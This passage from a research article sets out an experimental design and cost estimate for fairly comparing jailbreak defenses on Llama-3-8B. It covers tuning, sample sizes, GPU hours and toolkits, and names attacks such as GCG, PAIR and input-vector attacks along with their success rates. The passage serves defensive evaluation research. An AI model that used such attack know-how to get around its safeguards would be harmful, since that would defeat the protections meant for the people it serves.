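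Some attacks try to make a model begin its reply with a standard agreeable opening supplied with the benchmark. Beyer and colleagues found that a circuit-breaker model and several other defended models gave this kind of opening an extremely low probability even when the question was harmless, probably because the models' training data had included similar phrases. Such a model can resist attacks that aim for that opening and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

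Unfair scoring can also favour the baseline. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied routers, which send each request to one of several models, and used the best single model as the baseline. Choosing that model on the test data instead of the training data made its rate of harmful answers look 0.3 to 3.0 points lower when training and test requests covered the same categories, and 4.5 to 11.3 points lower in the more realistic case where the test categories were not in the training data.

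Beyer and colleagues also present the case against stricter standards. Strong attacks can require hundreds of thousands of model queries per request, so large datasets could exclude researchers with little computing power. Small datasets let people test ideas quickly and are sufficient when an effect is large. A carefully chosen set of 100 questions can approximate a model's score on the more than 15,000 in MMLU. Harm is partly a matter of interpretation, so a perfect judge may be impossible, but researchers keep improving existing judges. Image generation advanced rapidly even though its quality measures were widely criticized. Beyer and colleagues also suggest that researchers should perhaps rely less on judging answers and more on studying what happens inside a model, though MMDR shows that internal measures can mislead as well.

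These arguments justify using small tests to find out whether a defense works at all. The 41 requests in the attack on input vectors were enough for that, at least according to StrongREJECT, but not for ranking circuit breakers and RepBend. The argument that progress continues despite poor measures is also weaker than it looks. Accuracy in metric learning kept rising after 2020, largely because pretrained networks improved, but that did not make the earlier claims about new losses correct.

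## The design and cost of a fair comparison of defenses

A fair comparison would retrain every defense from the same model on the same data, tune each one equally, and then attack each with settings tuned against that defense. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. On generous assumptions about running times, it would take about 30,000 GPU hours, or 15 times what Simko and colleagues used for all their training and experiments. A scaled-down version would take about a quarter of that.

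### Methods, data and tuning

The comparison needs at least five methods: ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, circuit breakers, RepBend, and the triplet defense with and without generated hard negatives. Refusal fine-tuning is the baseline, and a loss on hidden states that can't beat it adds complexity for no benefit. For circuit breakers, the hyperparameter search would include the balance between pushing harmful states away and holding harmless ones in place, which the original schedule fixes in advance.

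All five methods would start from Llama-3-8B and use the same training examples, including borderline harmless prompts, which strongly affect over-refusal. They would also train the same number of weights. Simko and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. The number of weights in these matrices depends on their rank, which Simko and colleagues set to 16. Giving one method a higher rank would repeat the metric learning error of comparing embeddings of different lengths.

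Each method would get 50 trials, as in Musgrave and colleagues' experiment, to search over the learning rate, the number of steps, and the method's own weights and margins. Fifty trials may be too few for the triplet defense's many settings, so researchers should also plot the best result so far against the number of trials. If a method is still improving at trial 50, its final score understates what it can do.

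Tuning can greatly change a defense's results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched over the settings of two defenses against harmful fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, tuning one of them, Booster, lowered the average harmfulness score after a weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a full-strength attack, every version of both defenses still scored at least 0.82. Finding both results required tuning the defenses and testing them against both attacks.

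### Selecting settings and tuning the attacks

Researchers would choose settings using harm categories that are absent from the final test. For example, they could use requests about fraud and weapons for development and keep requests about harassment and cybercrime for the test. The training data would also exclude the test categories. This corresponds to testing an image network on bird species it has never seen. Rotating the development categories, as in cross-validation, would be more reliable, but four rotations would require four times as many training runs.

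The search would keep the version with the lowest attack success rate among those that stay useful. Researchers need to set the limits for usefulness in advance, and these should cover written answers and borderline harmless prompts. Hossain and colleagues applied a similar rule to attacks, discarding any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. They justify using only this test by showing that when its score fell by at least 10%, scores on four other capability tests usually did too. That doesn't rule out written answers getting worse while multiple-choice scores hold up, as happened with RepBend on Llama-3-8B.

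Defenses have different weak points, so each needs its own search for the best attack settings, again using only development requests. The attacks would get the same amount of computation per request against every defense. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing this amount because many attacks succeed more often when they run longer. They also recommend having people check about 100 answers for each new defense, which matters here because judges make more errors on garbled text. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) offers some help in choosing a judge. It compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers and found that one called JADES agreed best with people.

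### Varying hardness and detecting collapse

To test whether hard examples cause damage, researchers need to vary hardness alone. They could measure how far each harmful example lies from the nearest harmless one in the original model, sort the examples by this distance into five equal groups, and train the triplet defense on each group separately. The groups should have similar answer lengths and use identical harmless data. A sixth version would replace all the harmful states with generated hard ones, instead of the usual 30%. This version comes closest to the metric learning practice of training on only the hardest examples. Training each version with five seeds would produce 30 models.

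If over-refusal and garbled answers become steadily more common from the farthest group to the nearest, the warning from metric learning applies to these defenses. If their rates don't change, the warning probably doesn't apply, at least over the range of hardness tested.

Researchers would also record the distances between all pairs of hidden states, separately for harmful, borderline and ordinary harmless prompts. RepBend and the triplet defense are designed to shrink the distances among harmful states, so a decrease there is no cause for concern. A decrease among borderline prompts would indicate the partial failure described earlier.

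Large distances don't rule out dimensional collapse, which the effective rank detects:

effective rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the hidden states along one of their principal directions. If four directions each have a variance of 4, the effective rank is 16²/64 = 4. If one has a variance of 15.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the effective rank is about 1.04, although the total variance is still 16.

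### How many requests the test needs

In the attack on input vectors, 12% of requests succeeded against the triplet defense without hard negatives and 5% with them. Suppose these are the true rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of requests needed to detect such a difference, which for one answer per request becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² V / δ²

The difference δ is 0.07. The constant z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The constant z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. V is the variance of the difference between the two defenses' scores, where a request scores 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

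If each defense faces its own random sample of requests, the two variances add up:

V = 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.153

The formula then gives n = 245 requests per method. With the 41 that Simko and colleagues used, an unpaired test would detect the difference only about a fifth of the time. A sample of 41 is large enough to detect a difference like 27% versus 5%, which is close to the gap between circuit breakers and the triplet defense with hard negatives.

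Using the same requests for both defenses can reduce the number needed. Some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defense, and in a paired comparison this shared difficulty cancels out. Only requests that succeed against one defense and fail against the other help to tell them apart. If b is the share that succeeds against both, then

V = 0.12 + 0.05 − 2b − 0.07²

| Requests that succeed against both defenses | Requests that succeed against only one | Requests needed |
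|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (successes unrelated) | 15.8% | 245 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 184 |
| 4% | 9% | 136 |
| 5% (the stronger defense fails only where the weaker one does) | 7% | 104 |

*Calculated from Miller's formula.*

Pairing therefore cuts the required number by more than half in the best case, but doesn't reduce it if the successes are unrelated. Researchers can't know the overlap in advance, so 250 is a sensible number to plan for. It also allows for multiple comparisons. Five methods form ten pairs, and a strict correction for ten tests multiplies the required number by 1.7, which raises it from 136 to 231 at an overlap of 4%.

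Sampling several answers per request also reduces noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging over answers can reveal differences several times smaller. Sampling more answers adds little time for attacks that search for a prompt, because the search takes most of the time and the model can then answer the same prompt repeatedly.

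### Seeds are not extra requests

With ten final models per method, 250 requests produce 2,500 results, but these results are not independent, because a request that succeeds against one model will probably succeed against others trained the same way. Miller reports a similar case, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while accounting for the repeated problems gave 1.62.

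Testing on more requests doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Even with unlimited requests, ten runs per method, each with a different seed, give 80% power to detect a 7-point difference only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 5.6 points. RepNoise's standard deviation was 14.84 in one repeated test, though on a different measure. With that much variation, a comparison would need about 70 runs per method. Ten runs are a reasonable start, but researchers should add more if the first few results differ widely.

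### Cost of the full design

The calculation applies the 12-hour training time and two-hour REINFORCE-GCG attack of Simko and colleagues to every method. This gives an upper estimate, since the simpler defenses train faster and most attacks are cheaper:

- search: 50 trials × 5 methods × 12 hours = 3,000 GPU hours
- final training: 10 seeds × 5 methods × 12 hours = 600 GPU hours
- final test: 250 requests × 50 models × 2 hours = 25,000 GPU hours

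The final test accounts for 87% of the 28,600-hour total. The 30 models for the hardness experiment would add 360 hours. Trying five settings of the compute-intensive attack on 20 development requests for each method would add another 1,000 hours.

These figures assume that researchers score the 250 models in the search with an attack that takes less compute than REINFORCE-GCG. Running REINFORCE-GCG on 100 requests for each model would take 50,000 hours, more than everything else combined.

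Some evidence suggests that fast attacks can guide the search. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) ran six common attacks on 300 harmful requests against 33 models. The full set took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 GPU, compared with about 5 seconds for an attack on the input vectors and about 1 second for sending the plain request. Across model families, the success rate of plain requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that of the full set, where 1 means an identical ranking. Results from the faster tests also broadly tracked those from the full set as circuit-breaker training went from 1 to 300 steps.

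At 5 seconds per request, scoring the search models, tuning the low-compute attack and running it on all the final models would take only about 90 GPU hours. This estimate may be optimistic. Hossain and colleagues found that a similar attack took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so they didn't search over its settings.

### What a cheaper design gives up

The sample-size calculation requires 250 attacks per method, but the full design uses 2,500 because it attacks each of a method's ten models with every request. Researchers could instead divide the requests among the ten models, 25 for each. Every method would still face all 250 requests, so the comparison would remain paired, and all ten seeds would contribute to the average.

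| Part of the experiment | Full design | Staged design |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the search | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Training the final models | 600 | 600 |
| Training for the hardness experiment | 360 | 360 |
| All cheap attacks | 90 | 90 |
| Tuning the expensive attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Final test with the expensive attack | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 30,050 | 7,550 |

*GPU hours, upper estimates. Capability and over-refusal tests are left out because they need only one answer per prompt.*

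The staged design mainly loses information about individual models. If one seed failed completely, 25 requests would be enough to detect it, because perhaps 22 attacks would succeed instead of one or two. A seed with a true attack success rate of 15% instead of 5% would probably go unnoticed, since the expected counts are about four and one. The design can therefore compare average results but provides little information about how much a developer risks by training a model only once.

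Relying on attacks that take little compute during the search is a larger risk. A high correlation across 33 very different models doesn't guarantee that five similar ones will be ranked correctly, and plain requests almost never succeed against strong defenses. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, circuit breakers did worse than RepBend and the triplet defense without hard negatives on plain requests, but better against PAIR. A search guided only by plain requests could therefore select the wrong settings. Running the six-attack set, which includes PAIR, in the final test could expose such a mistake but not correct it. This would add only about 600 GPU hours if the requests were divided in the same way.

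Even 7,550 GPU hours is beyond many academic groups. But researchers would need to run the full comparison only once if they released the models, data split and attack results. Adding a sixth method later would take about 1,400 GPU hours, less than the 2,000 that the triplet defense paper required. Beyer and colleagues similarly suggest using a small fixed dataset to try out ideas and the full dataset for headline claims. They warn that this fails if reviewers start accepting results on the small set as sufficient.

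### Existing toolkits

Researchers could start from a toolkit released by Hossain and colleagues, which can retrain seven defenses, including the triplet defense, and search over the settings of both defenses and attacks. When they checked their triplet code on Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 5%. The toolkit doesn't retrain circuit breakers or RepBend, and they used the released model to study circuit breakers.

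The main tests in *TamperBench* involve fine-tuning, which the triplet defense was not designed to resist. With a 40-trial search for each fine-tuning attack, the released triplet model and the undefended model both had an average harmfulness score of 0.85 after malicious attacks. A second version of the same StrongREJECT judge gave 0.70 for the triplet model and 0.76 for the undefended one, so whether the defense seems to help depends partly on the version of the judge. Simko co-wrote the paper, which makes the unfavourable result more credible but means the study is not fully independent.

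*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox with 12 attacks on fixed models, including REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and attacks on input vectors. The toolbox also has 13 judges and two sets of harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, and it records the computation each attack uses. It doesn't yet support defenses added around a model, but representation-based defenses don't need that support because they are part of the model's weights. Using one tested implementation for all defenses would also help avoid the formatting errors that can distort attack success rates.

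*evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired comparisons, repeated answers and multiple tests. In its reanalysis of a public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction. Together, these tools cover most of the attacks, judging and statistics. Researchers would still have to add the missing defenses, shared training data, a split by harm category, and the hardness experiment.

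### Attacks developed after publication

Attackers adapt once a defense is public, so a ranking based on current attacks may not last. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, which was trained against GCG and held up fairly well against similar attacks but remained vulnerable to PAIR.

Tuning attacks separately for each defense addresses part of this problem, and excluding one type of attack from all development work would give some indication of how a defense handles unfamiliar attacks. Neither can account for attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the final models are public, though, other researchers can run new attacks on all of them and see whether the ranking changes. The comparison would still test the narrower claim that papers on these defenses make, that a new loss improves on an old one under the same conditions.

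### Defenses within a larger system

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so how much a defense adds to the others may matter more than how well it works alone. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier studies that found no single best defense. It selects defenses within each stage, such as input filtering and output checking, and then tests combinations of the preferred ones across stages. A fair comparison of individual defenses would make that selection more reliable.

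Testing only the whole system would also make differences between defenses much harder to detect. Suppose an output filter independently blocks 90% of harmful answers. Attack success rates of 12% and 5% would fall to 1.2% and 0.5%, and an unpaired test would need about 2,700 requests per method, instead of 250, to detect the difference. The smaller gap may matter less to the developer, who could reasonably choose the defense that does less damage to harmless answers.

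However, the filter may not be independent of the defense. If it mostly catches the same answers that the better defense prevents, that defense adds little. Researchers can check this with little effort by running the filter on the saved answers, but this check doesn't account for a determined attacker, who would adapt to both safeguards at once. For open models, the defense's result without the filter matters more, since anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.
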